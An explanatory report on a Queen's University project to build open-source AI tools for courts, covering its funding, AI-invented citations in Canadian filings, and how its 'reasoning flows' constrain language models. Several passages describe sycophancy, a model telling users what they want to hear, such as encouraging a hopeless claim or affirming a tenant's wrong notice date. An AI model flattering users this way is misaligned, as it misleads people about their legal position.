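# Courtroom Intelligence: Samuel Dahan's Canadian-funded project on AI for courts

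## The grant and what it pays for

*Courtroom Intelligence: Co-Designing AI for Courts* is a five-year research project at Queen's University in Kingston, Ontario. Samuel Dahan, an associate professor in the university's Faculty of Law, leads it. The project aims to build artificial intelligence software for judges and court staff, test it with courts, and offer it as open source, so that anyone may read, use and change the code. In 2026 the Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council of Canada (NSERC), a federal body that funds university research in science and engineering, awarded Dahan $498,885 for the project (all sums here are in Canadian dollars).

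Dahan directs the Conflict Analytics Lab at Queen's. In 2023 the lab launched OpenJustice, a platform that lets lawyers build AI tools for legal tasks without writing code. The new project extends that platform to courts. According to Stanford Law School's biography page, *Samuel Dahan*, he also holds visiting posts at Cornell, Paris Dauphine, Harvard and the French civil-service school ENA, and heads the research division of Deel, a human-resources company.

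Tools of this kind run on language models, AI systems that are trained on large amounts of text and produce text in reply to a prompt. Two of their faults matter a great deal in law. One is hallucination, in which the model presents false content as fact, such as an invented court decision. In October 2025, McGill University's *Expert* (2025), a notice for journalists, reported that Quebec and several other jurisdictions had just imposed substantial fines on people whose court documents contained such inventions. The other is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they appear to want to hear. A sycophantic model may well encourage someone with a hopeless claim to sue. Queen's University's *Unlocking the power of AI for legal applications*, an account of the lab's earlier work, named sycophancy as one of the problems OpenJustice should solve, since a lawyer needs critical analysis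 rather than agreement.

In its announcement, the Queen's Law faculty gives both faults as reasons for the project, along with a shortage of legal help. In Canada, 78 per cent of people with a serious legal problem get no legal help, and many of them end up in court without a lawyer.

### The award and the program behind it

Queen's University announced the grant on July 7, 2026, in a list of 67 newly funded projects (Stein, 2026, *Queen's researchers awarded over $14 million for natural sciences and engineering research*). Dahan's was the only project from the law faculty and received the second-largest award on the list, behind a chemistry grant of $575,000. It was also the only one funded through Discovery Horizons, a small NSERC program that gave $4.7 million to 13 projects nationally, according to NSERC's *Minister Joly announces over $630 million federal investment in Canadian research*.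 Dahan's project received a little over a tenth of that money.

NSERC's public record of awards, *Funding decisions*, gives a different figure for Dahan's grant, $99,659. The two figures are consistent because the lists show only the first year's payment, according to a note to an earlier year's results, NSERC's *Discovery Research Program competition results*.

Discovery Horizons funds research that falls between disciplines. A project must advance at least two intertwined fields, one of them outside the natural sciences and engineering. The current rules, in NSERC's *Discovery Horizons*, are for the call that opened in May 2026, one round after Dahan's. The range of $50,000 to $100,000 a year was the same in his round, which Carleton University's *Discovery Horizons* summarizes. The maximum depends on team size: $50,000 a year for a single applicant, $75,000 for two, and $100,000 for three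 or more. Dahan applied with five others, so his team is getting nearly the maximum.

Applicants go through two stages. They first send a letter of intent, which peer reviewers rate on four points:

- whether the project needs reviewers from outside NSERC's usual committees
- whether it could reach its goals without mixing disciplines
- whether its parts could be split into separate proposals
- whether the mix of disciplines improves the training of students

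Applicants who pass write a full application, which goes to a committee that NSERC shares with Canada's funding agencies for health research and for the social sciences and humanities.

Most of the selection used to happen at the letter stage. NSERC (2025) published these figures in a June 2025 presentation to universities:

| Competition | Letters of intent | Invited to apply | Full applications | Awards | Success rate of full applications |
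|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 842 | 64 | 55 | 10 | 18% |
| 2023 | 410 | 58 | 50 | 16 | 32% |
| 2024 | 81 | 43 | 33 | 15 | 45% |
| 2025 | 84 | 50 | 37 | 11 | 30% |

The drop in letters after 2023 follows a rule change that bars researchers from holding one of these grants together with an ordinary Discovery Grant, NSERC's standard award to individual scientists. Letters for Dahan's round were due on June 16, 2025. NSERC's announcement of the 2026 results reports 13 awards but not the number of applications, so his odds are unknown, though they were probably similar to those in the preceding three years.

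The program requires that a proposal's primary objective be to advance knowledge in the natural sciences or engineering, and NSERC excludes proposals that only apply existing methods. A law professor may lead, provided a scientist or engineer is on the team, but fitting a commercial language model to the needs of a court would not be enough. This makes Queen's presentation of the project odd, because the public descriptions focus on judges and access to justice and give little detail about what will be new in the computing. The most likely candidate is the lab's central technique, the "reasoning flow", in which a legal expert lays out the steps of an analysis and the model has to follow them. The reviewers accepted the full argument, whatever it was. Among the Discovery Horizons awards that NSERC lists from 2022 to 2026, Dahan's is the only one in a law department.

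### A plan to build, under a headline about a study

Under the grant, Dahan will lead the development of an open-source "judicial AI" framework, which the team will pilot and evaluate, according to the university's announcement and a July 27, 2026 article in *Law Times*, a Canadian newspaper for lawyers. The headline of the article, *OpenJustice founder Samuel Dahan gets funds for global study*, described the subject of the study as courts' use of AI. The project has partners around the world, but the team will measure how its own tools perform rather than survey what AI the world's courts use and how well it works.

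Other studies do examine how courts already use AI. The European Union is funding one called ADJUST. According to the EU's research database CORDIS, it will map the automated decision-making that courts worldwide already apply, then compare the European Court of Human Rights with two Danish and two Italian courts. In April 2026, a Canadian legal magazine sent the country's courts more than a dozen questions about how they regulate generative AI and which tools they use (Mach, 2026, *Canadian Lawyer survey*). The outputs that Queen's has promised include no such survey.

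The first of the plan's two main areas is drafting. Queen's Law promises tools that help judges write decisions using a structured, standardized template with the steps of legal reasoning built in. It expects clearer decisions, less work and more consistency, especially in courts that handle many similar cases.

The second area is evidence, in particular deepfakes, which are images, video or recordings made or altered with AI to pass for real. The team will look at visual and audio signals and at metadata (information a file carries about its origin) to help courts decide whether an item is authentic and whether it meets the legal standard for admission. The commitment is looser than for drafting. Queen's Law writes that the project will "explore and evaluate methods" for evidence, whereas OpenJustice "will provide" drafting tools.

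The grant also pays for tools to find inconsistent decisions. The project calls the problem doctrinal drift, meaning that courts come to apply the same legal rule differently in similar cases. The software would use statistics and language models to compare the reasoning in many judgments and identify where judges are applying a precedent unevenly. This may be difficult because courts also change the law on purpose, case by case, and a tool that flags every departure will flag the deliberate ones too. Queen's has not described how the software would distinguish deliberate changes from drift.

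Most existing legal AI systems draw on databases of statutes and judgments. The lab thinks this leaves out the practical knowledge of judges and lawyers, partly because more than 90 per cent of disputes end without a formal ruling and so leave no trace in legal texts. It therefore wants experts to write down their reasoning. The statistic is a better argument for tools that advise people on settling a dispute than for tools that help judges, since a judge drafting a decision is dealing with one of the few disputes that do end in a ruling. But a published judgment may still omit how the judge reached the decision, so the argument for recording expert reasoning also applies to courts.

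By the end, the team expects to have produced benchmarks for judicial AI (standard sets of test tasks for comparing systems), policy guidance for courts and regulators, and a validated platform ready for wider use. The benchmarks could be the most useful of the three, because a court could use them to judge a commercial product even if it never adopts OpenJustice. Queen's Law says the project will move from design and pilot testing to full evaluation and sharing of results, but gives no dates for these stages. Five years from the award would be about 2031. The project does not appear to have made news again between the *Law Times* article and early December 2026.

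### Who is taking part

The partner list is long, and for most of the names on it Queen's has published no specific role.

NSERC lists five co-applicants with Dahan on the grant: Ceren Kolsarici, Yuri Levin, Noah Weisbord, Jake Okechukwu Effoduh and Mikhail Nediak. Weisbord is an associate professor of law at McGill University who works on criminal law, including self-defence and group liability. Effoduh is an assistant professor of law at Toronto Metropolitan University whose fields include AI and international human rights law, and he has informed AI policy in the United States, Brazil and Nigeria, according to his faculty profile, *Jake Effoduh*. Both universities are on the project's partner list. NSERC's record gives no affiliation for the other three co-applicants, but at least one of them is presumably a scientist or engineer, because the program requires one on a team led by a lawyer.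 Queen's also names its Smith School of Business and its Department of Electrical and Computer Engineering as participants, but has not said publicly how they divide the work.

The announcement also lists three foreign academic partners: Harvard Law School, University College London, and "Leiden University / Council of Europe". Dahan's visiting post at Harvard may explain its inclusion. The Council of Europe is the intergovernmental human-rights organization in Strasbourg, and the announcement does not explain its connection with Leiden. No task has been published for any of the three partners.

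The announcement lists three judicial participants, who are Thomas Cromwell, a former justice of the Supreme Court of Canada; the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases; and the Hong Kong Judiciary. Their involvement lends weight to Dahan's claim that the project is "truly co-designed with courts". He says the team is working directly with judges, clerks and legal practitioners. Queen's has not said whether the French court or the Hong Kong Judiciary will supply judgments, host pilots or make judges available, or whether either has agreed to use the result. It has not named a sitting Canadian court either, though one may be involved, since the announcement introduces its list with the word "include".

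Under NSERC's rules, only researchers eligible for its funds can be co-applicants, which in practice means people at Canadian universities and colleges. Everyone else joins as a collaborator and has no access to the grant. The French and Hong Kong courts, like Harvard and University College London, would therefore be contributing at their own expense and deciding for themselves how much to contribute.

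### How far the money goes

The grant of $498,885 over five years averages about $99,800 a year. That is more than twice the average Discovery Grant in NSERC's 2025 competition, which was $46,967 a year according to the council's 2025 presentation. But a Discovery Grant normally supports one researcher's program, and this grant has six applicants, so it comes to about $16,600 a year for each.

The grant looks even smaller beside the training plan, which calls for more than 20 trainees, from undergraduates to postdoctoral fellows, to work on the platform in each of the five years. If the whole grant went to 20 of them, each would get just under $5,000 a year, with nothing left for computing, travel to partner courts or the experts who write the reasoning steps. So most of the trainees must be part-time, have other funding, or both.

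Queen's Law puts earlier support for OpenJustice at more than $2 million. The money came from two federal councils, NSERC (through its Alliance program) and the Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council (SSHRC), and from the Law Foundation of Ontario, the research-partnership organization Mitacs and the project's own partners. Queen's University reported a package of over $1.3 million that included $462,160 from NSERC Alliance and Mitacs together and $400,000 from SSHRC. Weaver reported more than $1.8 million from NSERC and project partners in *Conflict Analytics Lab funded to improve client access to Pro Bono Ontario*. These figures almost certainly overlap, so they cannot be added up. They show that the platform was already operating before the courts project began, and that the new grant mainly has to cover adapting and testing it.

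Dahan says the lab is also preparing a proposal for the 2027 Innovation Fund of the Canada Foundation for Innovation (CFI), which pays for research infrastructure. The project would cost roughly $3.9 million, nearly eight times the NSERC grant, and would build computing and secure data storage in Canada solely for legal AI. Dahan calls it the first of its kind in the country.

The lab wants such a facility because it prefers open-weight models, which are language models whose developers have published the trained parameters, the numbers that determine what a model produces. A court can run an open-weight model on its own machines, so draft judgments and sealed files never leave the building. Many of the best-known chatbots run only on servers that their makers control, so a court that uses one has to send its documents to an outside company. The lab also reports that small open-weight models,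 when they follow expert-written steps, can match much larger frontier models (the most capable ones available at a given time) at a fraction of the cost. But even small models need suitable hardware and people to maintain it, which many courts and legal-aid offices lack. The proposed facility would let them run open-weight models on shared Canadian machines. If CFI turns the proposal down, courts that want to use the platform this way will have to find the computing themselves.

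## AI-written court filings and people without lawyers

Queen's Law presents the project as a response to a worldwide shortage of legal help. It gives no source for the 78 per cent figure for Canada or for its claim that nearly five billion people lack adequate legal assistance. The five billion figure probably comes from a 2019 estimate by the World Justice Project, a research organization in Washington, that 5.1 billion people lacked meaningful access to justice. That estimate used a very broad definition. About 4.5 billion of those people could not use legal protections because they lacked things such as identity papers, proof of title to their homes or a formal job. About 1.5 billion had a legal problem they could not resolve, and many people belonged to both groups. The five billion figure is therefore a poor guide to how many people need help with a court case.

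The Canadian figure is harder to interpret because Queen's Law doesn't define "serious legal issue" or "help". A survey that counts only a lawyer's advice as help will show a much larger gap than one that also counts a clinic, a union or a government hotline.

According to Mach (2026), in *GenAI is changing how self-represented parties engage with Canada’s courts*, Statistics Canada reported in March 2026 that at least one party had no lawyer at some point in 65 per cent of the family cases active in 2024 and 2025. People without lawyers, known as self-represented litigants, also filed 37 per cent of the applications for leave to appeal that the Supreme Court of Canada received in 2025.

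### What judges are receiving

Many people without lawyers now use AI to write their court documents. Mach describes a refugee claimant from Nigeria, a transgender woman suing over her detention in a British Columbia hospital, and separated parents disputing parenting time. Judges say such filings have become cleaner and longer, and take more checking.

The most detailed complaint from a judge came on October 7, 2026, in *1182573 B.C. Ltd. v Gerber*, after a man representing himself told Justice Susan Griffin of the British Columbia Court of Appeal that he relied on AI for his submissions. Griffin was concerned about how much judges had to read. Courts were getting long lists of irrelevant cases, and pleadings full of legal-sounding language that nobody could follow, in an increasingly aggressive tone. Judges are "a limited human resource", she wrote, and cannot always explain why an argument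 produced by AI has no merit. She did not point to any invented case in the man's submissions, Mach (2026) reported in *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings, BCCA justice warns*.

Amy Salyzyn, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Mach that she had heard the same from judges and tribunal members across the country. Nobody in these accounts has measured the change. Griffin only suspects that AI wrote some of the material she described, and there is too little data to say how many litigants use AI.

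Good writing can also make legal errors harder to notice. Justice David Masuhara of the British Columbia Supreme Court told CBA National, the magazine of the Canadian Bar Association, about a polished submission from a person without a lawyer that cited 20 cases. The opposing lawyer looked for them and could find only one. Masuhara considered it fortunate that the other side had a lawyer. In a family case where neither spouse has a lawyer, the judge may be the only person able to do that search.

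### Counting the invented cases

Damien Charlotin, a French lecturer in legal data analysis, keeps a worldwide database of court decisions about AI-invented material. It grew from 712 cases at the end of 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) to 2,334 in late November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

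For Canada there is a separate count by Courtready, an organization that builds tools for people in litigation. Its co-founder, the former litigator Tom Macintosh Zheng, put the total at 186 decisions in early July (Macintosh Zheng (2026), in *How 249 Canadian courts and tribunals are addressing AI use*). The two counts follow different rules:

| | Charlotin, in *AI Hallucination Cases* | Courtready |
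|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Worldwide, strongest for the United States | Canadian courts and tribunals since January 2024 |
| Latest total | 2,334 (November 23, 2026) | 186 (early July 2026) |
| Test for inclusion | The court finds or implies that a party relied on AI-invented material, with some exceptions | The court flags a cited case that does not exist, whoever or whatever invented it |
| Other AI errors, such as false quotations | Included | Counted separately |

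Robert reports that Charlotin's database includes cases from dozens of countries besides the United States, so the two counts almost certainly overlap and should not be added together. Both also include decisions that end in a warning, so neither is a count of punishments.

Both counts miss fakes that nobody noticed, and courts often leave out details. *Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts* (Macintosh Zheng, 2026) reports that the first 111 Canadian decisions named 211 fictitious cases, but 54 of those decisions mentioned fakes without identifying them. In 29 of the 111, the court did not establish whether AI was the source.

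The worldwide numbers appear to be falling. Robert gives Charlotin's figures for 2026 as 462 cases in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth, a total of 1,390. Charlotin attributes the fall mostly to better models and tools. It is probably real but smaller than it looks. If those figures cover the whole database, 944 other cases date from earlier years, but the database held only 712 cases when 2026 began. In that case, Charlotin must have found more than 200 older cases during the year, and the counts for the latest quarters will presumably grow in the same way.

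In Canada, Courtready had found seven such decisions from 2024 and 80 from 2025, and its running total reached 138 in mid-April 2026, according to CBA National's *The missing defendant in Canada's fictitious case law crisis* (2026). The total was 186 by early July, so the first half of 2026 had produced roughly as many decisions as all of 2025.

Charlotin told Robert that there are not that many cases, all things considered. Macintosh Zheng calls the problem systemic. They can disagree about these numbers because nobody knows how many filings AI helped to write, so nobody can calculate what share of them contain fakes. Macintosh Zheng is developing a citation-checking tool, so he has some interest in the problem being large. But his evidence that fakes have turned up in 42 Canadian courts and tribunals does show that it is widespread.

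Self-represented litigants filed the fictitious cases in 87 of those first 111 Canadian decisions, or 78.4 per cent. The American share is lower, at about 59 per cent. Vaquill (2026), a legal-data company, counted 885 self-represented litigants among 1,492 US entries in Charlotin's database in October, and 587 entries involving lawyers.

### From a chatbot to a costs order

In a Quebec divorce case, a man representing himself before the Court of Appeal prepared written arguments about the division of assets that cited four decisions ChatGPT had made up, two of them supposedly from the Supreme Court of Canada. He then consulted a lawyer and learned that the cases did not exist, but he filed the arguments without removing them. On August 11, 2026, the court ordered him to pay his ex-wife $1,000, according to The Canadian Press' *Quebec man ordered to pay $1,000* (2026).

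In *Hussein v Canada*, a 2025 immigration case, the Federal Court could not find several authorities cited by the applicant's lawyer. The court had to issue several directions for copies before the lawyer disclosed having used Visto.ai, a research tool for immigration practitioners. The tool had invented two cases and misdescribed a real one, according to Bennett Jones' *Update Requirements and Guidelines From Canadian Regulators*.

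Penalties vary widely. In August 2026, a Nova Scotia court threw out a self-represented man's whole appeal after he blamed AI for misleading filings, and described the case as "fundamentally tainted" by his conduct (Mach (2026), in *Nova Scotia court tosses out self-represented litigant’s appeal after he blames AI*). Two months earlier, a lawyer had to pay the Law Society of Ontario $31,150 in costs. An expert quoted in Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) called it the highest such figure from any Canadian court or tribunal.

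Of the 249 Canadian courts and tribunals that Macintosh Zheng examined, 167 had no AI policy for the parties before them. Nineteen required parties to disclose AI use and six prohibited some uses, though none banned AI for legal research. Ontario makes parties certify that every case they cite is authentic. Macintosh Zheng doubts that this helps much, since a person who does not know that chatbots invent cases will sign in good faith. The Quebec man did know, so a certificate might have deterred him, or at least made the penalty easier to justify.

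### How often legal AI tools are wrong

The best-known error rates date from 2024, when Stanford researchers tested research products sold to lawyers. These products use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software looks up real legal documents and a language model answers from them. They still hallucinated on 17 to 33 per cent of queries. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) takes this range from the study's 2025 journal version, but the tests were done in 2024, and legal products have changed models since.

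Queen's University's *How Samuel Dahan is democratizing AI for legal professionals* cites an unnamed "recent study" for an error rate as high as 88 per cent for CoCounsel, the AI assistant of the publisher Thomson Reuters. That figure is so far above the Stanford range that it deserves little weight without details of the test behind it.

Court records offer some evidence on 2026, but not a rate. Charlotin's falling numbers suggest improvement, but in April a lawyer before a US federal appeals court admitted using CoCounsel for a faulty filing, and the court warned that the risk remains with tools from trusted providers. Vaquill found a named tool in 117 of the US entries involving lawyers, including ChatGPT or another GPT model in about 57 and a product sold to lawyers in roughly 30 to 40. These counts don't show that ChatGPT is less reliable, since far more people may be using it.

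Better tools may also change the kinds of errors in court filings. A system that retrieves real cases is less likely to invent one, but it can still misstate what a case decided. By June 2026, Courtready had found 28 Canadian decisions about AI misuse other than fictitious citations. Macintosh Zheng describes these decisions in Slaw's *Beyond Fake Cases*. One party quoted paragraph 150 of a decision that has 124 paragraphs. Another relied on six real sections of British Columbia's condominium law, none of which said what he claimed. During an Ontario motion, the judge called a recess so that one side could look for a quotation its opponent could not find in the cited case.

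A quick search shows when a cited case does not exist, but it takes longer to catch a real case that does not support the argument, because someone has to read it. Twenty of the 28 decisions came from tribunals, which are busier and less formal than courts, and 25 involved self-represented litigants.

### Help for one side, work for the other

Without a chatbot, many of these litigants would have no help at all. In *Halton v. Rewa*, a 2025 Ontario case, a man who had cited non-existent cases admitted using AI and said he could not hire a lawyer, according to Torkin Manes, a Toronto law firm. The lawyer Barry Sookman said in a June 2026 speech that decades of legal aid, simpler procedures and free clinics have not made legal services affordable for many Canadians (Sookman (2026)). Chief Justice Richard Wagner calls AI both promising and problematic for courts but sees a chance to improve access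 (Bronskill (2026), in *Artificial intelligence ‘promising and problematic’ for courts, chief justice says*).

The benefits are hard to see in court records. A judge writes about AI when a citation is fake, but has no reason to mention it when a litigant used a chatbot to find the right form or organize a decent argument. Any database built from judgments will therefore include the failures and miss most of the successes. The judges' remark that filings are cleaner is one of the few signs of benefit reported by people with no stake in the technology.

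These filings burden other people. An opponent with a lawyer pays for every hour the lawyer spends looking for cases that do not exist, and $1,000 will not cover many of those hours. Family lawyers also worry about what Law360 Canada's *AI-powered divorce* calls "agentic flooding", in which one spouse uses AI to bury the other in automated legal demands. Litigants in unrelated cases suffer too. Alex Mok, a Vancouver lawyer, told Mach that British Columbia already has too few judges to hear each day's applications, for reasons that go well beyond AI.

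Better models will probably make AI more useful to people without lawyers and reduce the number of fake cases in filings. They will not necessarily make courts' work easier, because a litigant can use a chatbot to add ten pages to a filing with almost no effort, and the judge still has to read them.

### What a tool for judges could change

Software could take over the simplest checks. A database search can establish whether a case exists and whether a quotation appears in it, without a language model. Courts could check their own decisions the same way. Courtready found 38 wrong citation codes in nearly 2,500 Federal Court decisions, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Organization’s audit of Federal Court decisions finds dozens of inaccurate citations*. That error rate is low, about 1.5 per cent, and software could reduce it cheaply.

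It is harder to check whether a real case supports the argument it is cited for. A language model could find the relevant passage and flag a mismatch, but it could also be wrong, so the judge would still have to read the passage. Summaries of long filings could also be wrong. A rambling submission may contain one good point, and a summary that omits it would hurt a person who had no lawyer to make that point clearly.

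A tool for judges also helps only after a filing reaches the court, when the litigant has already taken the bad advice and the other side may have paid a lawyer to answer it. In *Courts have an AI problem. The solution is more and better AI* (CBA National, 2026), Jason Ward therefore wants courts to govern a limited AI tool for litigants. He reasons that people use unreliable chatbots because courts have offered them nothing better. OpenJustice could in principle serve that purpose, since the lab has already worked with the legal charity Pro Bono Ontario.

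Queen's Law cites flawed filings and wasted court time as reasons for the courts project, but none of the planned tools is specifically for screening what litigants file. Faster drafting might give judges more time to read, and a court could perhaps build a citation check on the platform, but Queen's has not announced one.

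## How OpenJustice turns a lawyer's reasoning into steps for an AI

The Conflict Analytics Lab started with software that predicted how disputes would end. By May 2020 it had released MyOpenCourt, a free web application that estimated how much severance pay a dismissed worker could expect. According to Witten (2020), in *Championing AI for social justice*, the estimates drew on negotiated settlements as well as court decisions because most employment disputes settle.

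Dahan and Xiaodan Zhu, a computer engineer at Queen's, were also building GILBERT, a language model for law. They planned to train it on millions of cases and other legal texts by having it fill in gaps in the text, then train it further for narrower jobs, such as judging whether two trademarks are confusingly similar. The lab used about 100,000 past European decisions for the trademark work. Dahan hoped the trademark tool would also reveal inconsistent rulings, and the new project's work on doctrinal drift shares that aim. According to Queen's Law, he had noticed such inconsistencies while working at the European Commission and the European Court of Justice.

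OpenJustice answers legal questions in prose, whereas a severance estimate gives a worker a number to bargain with but no legal analysis. The lab began developing OpenJustice in January 2021. The lab's papers date its launch to March 2023, although Queen's Law (2023) did not announce it until September 20 of that year. The first version drew on legislation, case law and thousands of questions that the lab's annotators had paired with answers.

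By Queen's Law's count, the second version of OpenJustice added retrieval-augmented generation, which commercial legal research products also use. The system ranks the legal texts it finds by relevance and jurisdiction, then passes the best passages to the language model with the user's question. The lab can add a new statute to the collection without retraining the model, and readers can check the source, but the search may return the wrong passage.

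*OpenJustice.ai*, the lab's 2023 paper by Dahan, Bhambhoria and colleagues, already lists retrieval as a feature of the first release and claims that retrieval makes manual checking unnecessary. That claim was too optimistic. The paper also acknowledges in the same paragraph that accurate citation is an unsolved problem, and Stanford researchers who tested the commercial products a year later found many errors.

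By February 2025, OpenJustice was handling about 20,000 queries a month. Queen's Law said at the time that it was trained on Canadian, American and French law. An undated page, OpenJustice's *No-Code Legal AI Creation Platform*, lists only the United States and Canada, "with limited coverage", so a user would be wise to check the platform's coverage of a given jurisdiction.

The third version, which the lab scheduled for summer 2025, lets lawyers put their own knowledge and reasoning into a language model they choose, such as GPT or Claude. The lab released the technology as open source on February 16, 2025, at a hackathon it ran with Stanford University. More than 100 people had six hours to build something, according to National Magazine's *Hacking toward legal innovation*. The winning team made a chatbot that collects the facts of an employment problem before a volunteer lawyer meets the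 client.

Queen's Law reported that users had built more than 40 custom models by July 2025. Most are probably existing language models that a lawyer has supplied with documents, instructions and examples, since that is what the interface accepts. The count does not show how many are used regularly.

### From training a model to steering one

The 2023 paper opens by declaring that general AI like ChatGPT cannot and should not be used for legal tasks. Two years later the lab was inviting lawyers to build on the models behind ChatGPT. In between came Bhambhoria, Dahan and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating AI for Law*, who describe OpenJustice as a system with three layers of data:

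- **Core data:** case law from the United States, Canada, France and the European Union, with thousands of annotated questions and answers.
- **Feedback:** corrections and ratings from users. The lab wanted to limit the open version to people with legal training, to keep the quality of the feedback high.
- **Private data:** material from partner organizations, which the lab uses to make custom models for them.

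At that stage the lab still expected to improve the model itself. The paper considers three ways: building a legal model from scratch, training an existing model further (fine-tuning), or training a small one. The lab was trying the last two. Building from scratch looked expensive and uncertain, because BloombergGPT, a model made for finance, had not outperformed GPT-4. The lab also had law students compare GPT-4's answers with human ones, and they complained mostly that GPT-4's were vague, rambling and lacked citations, faults that more legal training data would not obviously fix.

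Dahan argues that much of what lawyers know is never written down in legal texts. National Law Review's *Legal AI's Next Phase* (2025) adds that extra legal text helps a model summarize or redraft a document, because the user has already supplied the structure. But when a model has to apply a legal test with several parts, it tends to fill the gaps with something plausible.

OpenJustice stores a lawyer's steps separately from the model, so they remain usable when a better model replaces it. This practical advantage may be the strongest one. If the lab had fine-tuned a legal model in 2024, that model would now be competing with far stronger general ones.

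The lab continues the third layer through its commercial partnerships. Miller Thomson, a Canadian law firm, agreed to work with the lab on a custom model trained on the firm's own data. Deel, a human-resources company, agreed to test tools that extract useful points from case law and predict how the law would classify a worker, for instance as an employee or a contractor.

Dahan heads Deel's research division and, according to his biography at the National Law Review, was once its chief of policy. Stanford Law School credits him with leading development of the Deel AI Classifier. Deel has a commercial interest in how employment law classifies workers because the services it sells depend on those classifications. Queen's does not list Deel as a partner in the courts project. Still, a court that wanted to use an employment tool from the platform should ask who wrote the steps and who paid for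 the work. A slant would at least be easier to find in written steps than in a model's training data.

### Inside a reasoning flow

Lawyers often analyse a problem in four stages, known as IRAC: issue, rule, application and conclusion. The issue is the legal question the facts raise, and the rule is the statute or precedent that governs it. The lawyer then works out what the rule means for those facts and reaches a conclusion that answers the question. Linna and Linna (2025), in *Judicial Requirements for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, use IRAC to work out what a judge would need from an AI system. They regard the rule and its application as the hardest stages. Even finding the rule can mean checking which version of a statute was in force at the time and whether a more specific law displaces it.

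A chatbot can write an answer under those four headings without checking any of these things. A reasoning flow makes each stage a separate task, and an expert sets their order. According to Queen's Law, lawyers use a visual interface to lay out a flow's steps, such as identifying statutes, evaluating evidence and applying precedent.

*CoDial* (Shayanfar, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the lab, gives the most detailed public account of how this can work. It tests the method on everyday tasks such as booking a taxi and does not mention OpenJustice by name. Qu, a student who worked on the platform, connects the two, describing work that included research on CoDial's flows within OpenJustice and breaking legal principles into smaller parts that fit a graph. The platform may differ from the paper in its details.

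In CoDial, the expert's flow is a chart of boxes, called nodes, joined by arrows. There are four main kinds of node:

| Node | What the expert writes | What happens when the tool runs |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The facts needed, with sample answers and a rule for when to ask | The model looks for each fact in the conversation, and the program asks for any that are missing |
| External action | A call to other software | The program runs a calculation, queries a database or calls a language model |
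| Inform | A message with blanks | The program fills in the blanks and shows the message |
| Inform and confirm | A message and a follow-up question | The program waits for the user's reply and follows the matching arrow |

An arrow can have a condition written in ordinary language. The expert also writes replies that can be used at any point, such as an answer to a greeting, and replies to requests the chart does not cover.

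A large language model then translates the chart into a program written in Colang, a language that the chipmaker NVIDIA created for controlling chatbots. This happens before anyone uses the tool. When it runs, a second and usually smaller model works inside the program, which repeats the same cycle each time the user writes:

1. It checks whether the message is a greeting or something else with a fixed reply.
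2. For every fact on the expert's list, it asks the model whether the user has just supplied or changed the value, and stores the result.
3. If a fact has changed, it clears any later results that depended on the old value.
4. It works through a series of if-then tests to find the step the conversation has reached, and carries out that step.
5. If no step fits, it asks the model to choose from the replies that the expert has allowed.

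The model mostly does small reading tasks, such as finding a date in a message, while ordinary code selects the next step. A lawyer could instead paste the same steps into a chatbot's instructions, but then whether they were followed would also depend on the model. When Shayanfar and colleagues had the model select the next step instead of the code, accuracy on one set of tasks fell from 60 to 47 per cent.

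Retrieval can be one of the actions in a flow. *OpenJustice*, a paper by Merane, David and colleagues, a Swiss team that had help from the Queen's developers, has legal experts write the flow, developers upload the documents to search, and the public chat with the result. Its sample question is whether the police can seize nine grams of cannabis from someone who smokes it. Ordinary retrieval searches for text that resembles the question, while a flow lets the expert specify which law to look up and when.

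While the program runs, it stores the value of every fact and a marker for each completed step. A user who gets an odd reply can look at these values and trace the reply to a line of code. In one test conversation about planning a party, the program asked how many guests were coming, and the stored values showed that this field was still empty. Queen's Law promises that courts will be able to audit the system's outputs. That would require a permanent record of the values and of the flow and model versions, so that an appeal court could examine them months later, but the lab has not described such a record.

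People do most of the checking before anyone uses the tool. The expert can correct the chart, request changes to the program in plain language or edit the code. Once the tool is running, the program stops for the user's approval only at a confirm node. In a tool for courts, the user could be the judge, and a designer could place a confirm node before every legal conclusion. A tenant using a chatbot alone can confirm the facts but doesn't know enough law to check the legal conclusions.

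### A tenant's notice

One sample question in Bhambhoria and colleagues comes from a tenant whose landlord had ignored a maintenance problem for most of a year. The tenant wanted to leave when the lease ended on April 30. The lease allowed notice until March 31, but the landlord had emailed to ask for it by March 1. The tenant asked whether to reply that the contract gave them until March 31.

A model could easily produce a fluent answer of yes, because the tenant has read the contract correctly and a landlord cannot normally rewrite a contract by email. The tenant is also hoping for a yes, so a sycophantic model is more likely to give that answer.

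The law student who answered for the lab started from a different rule. Under Ontario's Residential Tenancies Act, a tenant must give at least 60 days' notice before the end of a fixed-term lease, or the tenancy continues, normally from month to month. Sixty days before April 30 is March 1. The act also voids lease terms that are inconsistent with it, so the tenant should not rely on the later date in the lease. Notice on March 31 would be only 30 days' notice, and the tenant could owe rent for May.

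A reasoning flow for this question might have these steps:

1. **Facts.** Ask for the province, the type of lease, its end date and the notice date it contains.
2. **Issue.** Set the question: what is the last day to give notice and still leave on April 30?
3. **Rule.** Retrieve the province's current law on notice and store the minimum period, here 60 days.
4. **Second rule.** Retrieve the law on lease terms that conflict with the statute.
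5. **Application.** Subtract 60 days from April 30 in ordinary code, and compare the result with the date in the lease.
6. **Conclusion.** Tell the tenant to give notice by March 1, and show the sections and the calculation.

The expert can write the program so that it reaches the last step only once the notice period is filled in. The model then cannot answer from the lease alone. A strong current model may well find the 60-day rule without this help, so the flow matters mainly when the model misses it.

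The first step matters too, because the tenant's post names no province. The lab took its questions from a legal advice forum on Reddit and told its students, who had trained in Canadian law, to treat questions about American law as Canadian wherever possible. So the 60-day answer, though right for Ontario, may have been wrong for the person who asked. A program that required a province would have prompted the user for it before continuing.

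The student's answer never works out the March 1 date, and it cites a law firm's web page that, judging by its address, is about pet custody. If an expert copied that citation into a flow, every tenant who used the tool would get it until someone noticed the mistake.

### Writing and maintaining the steps

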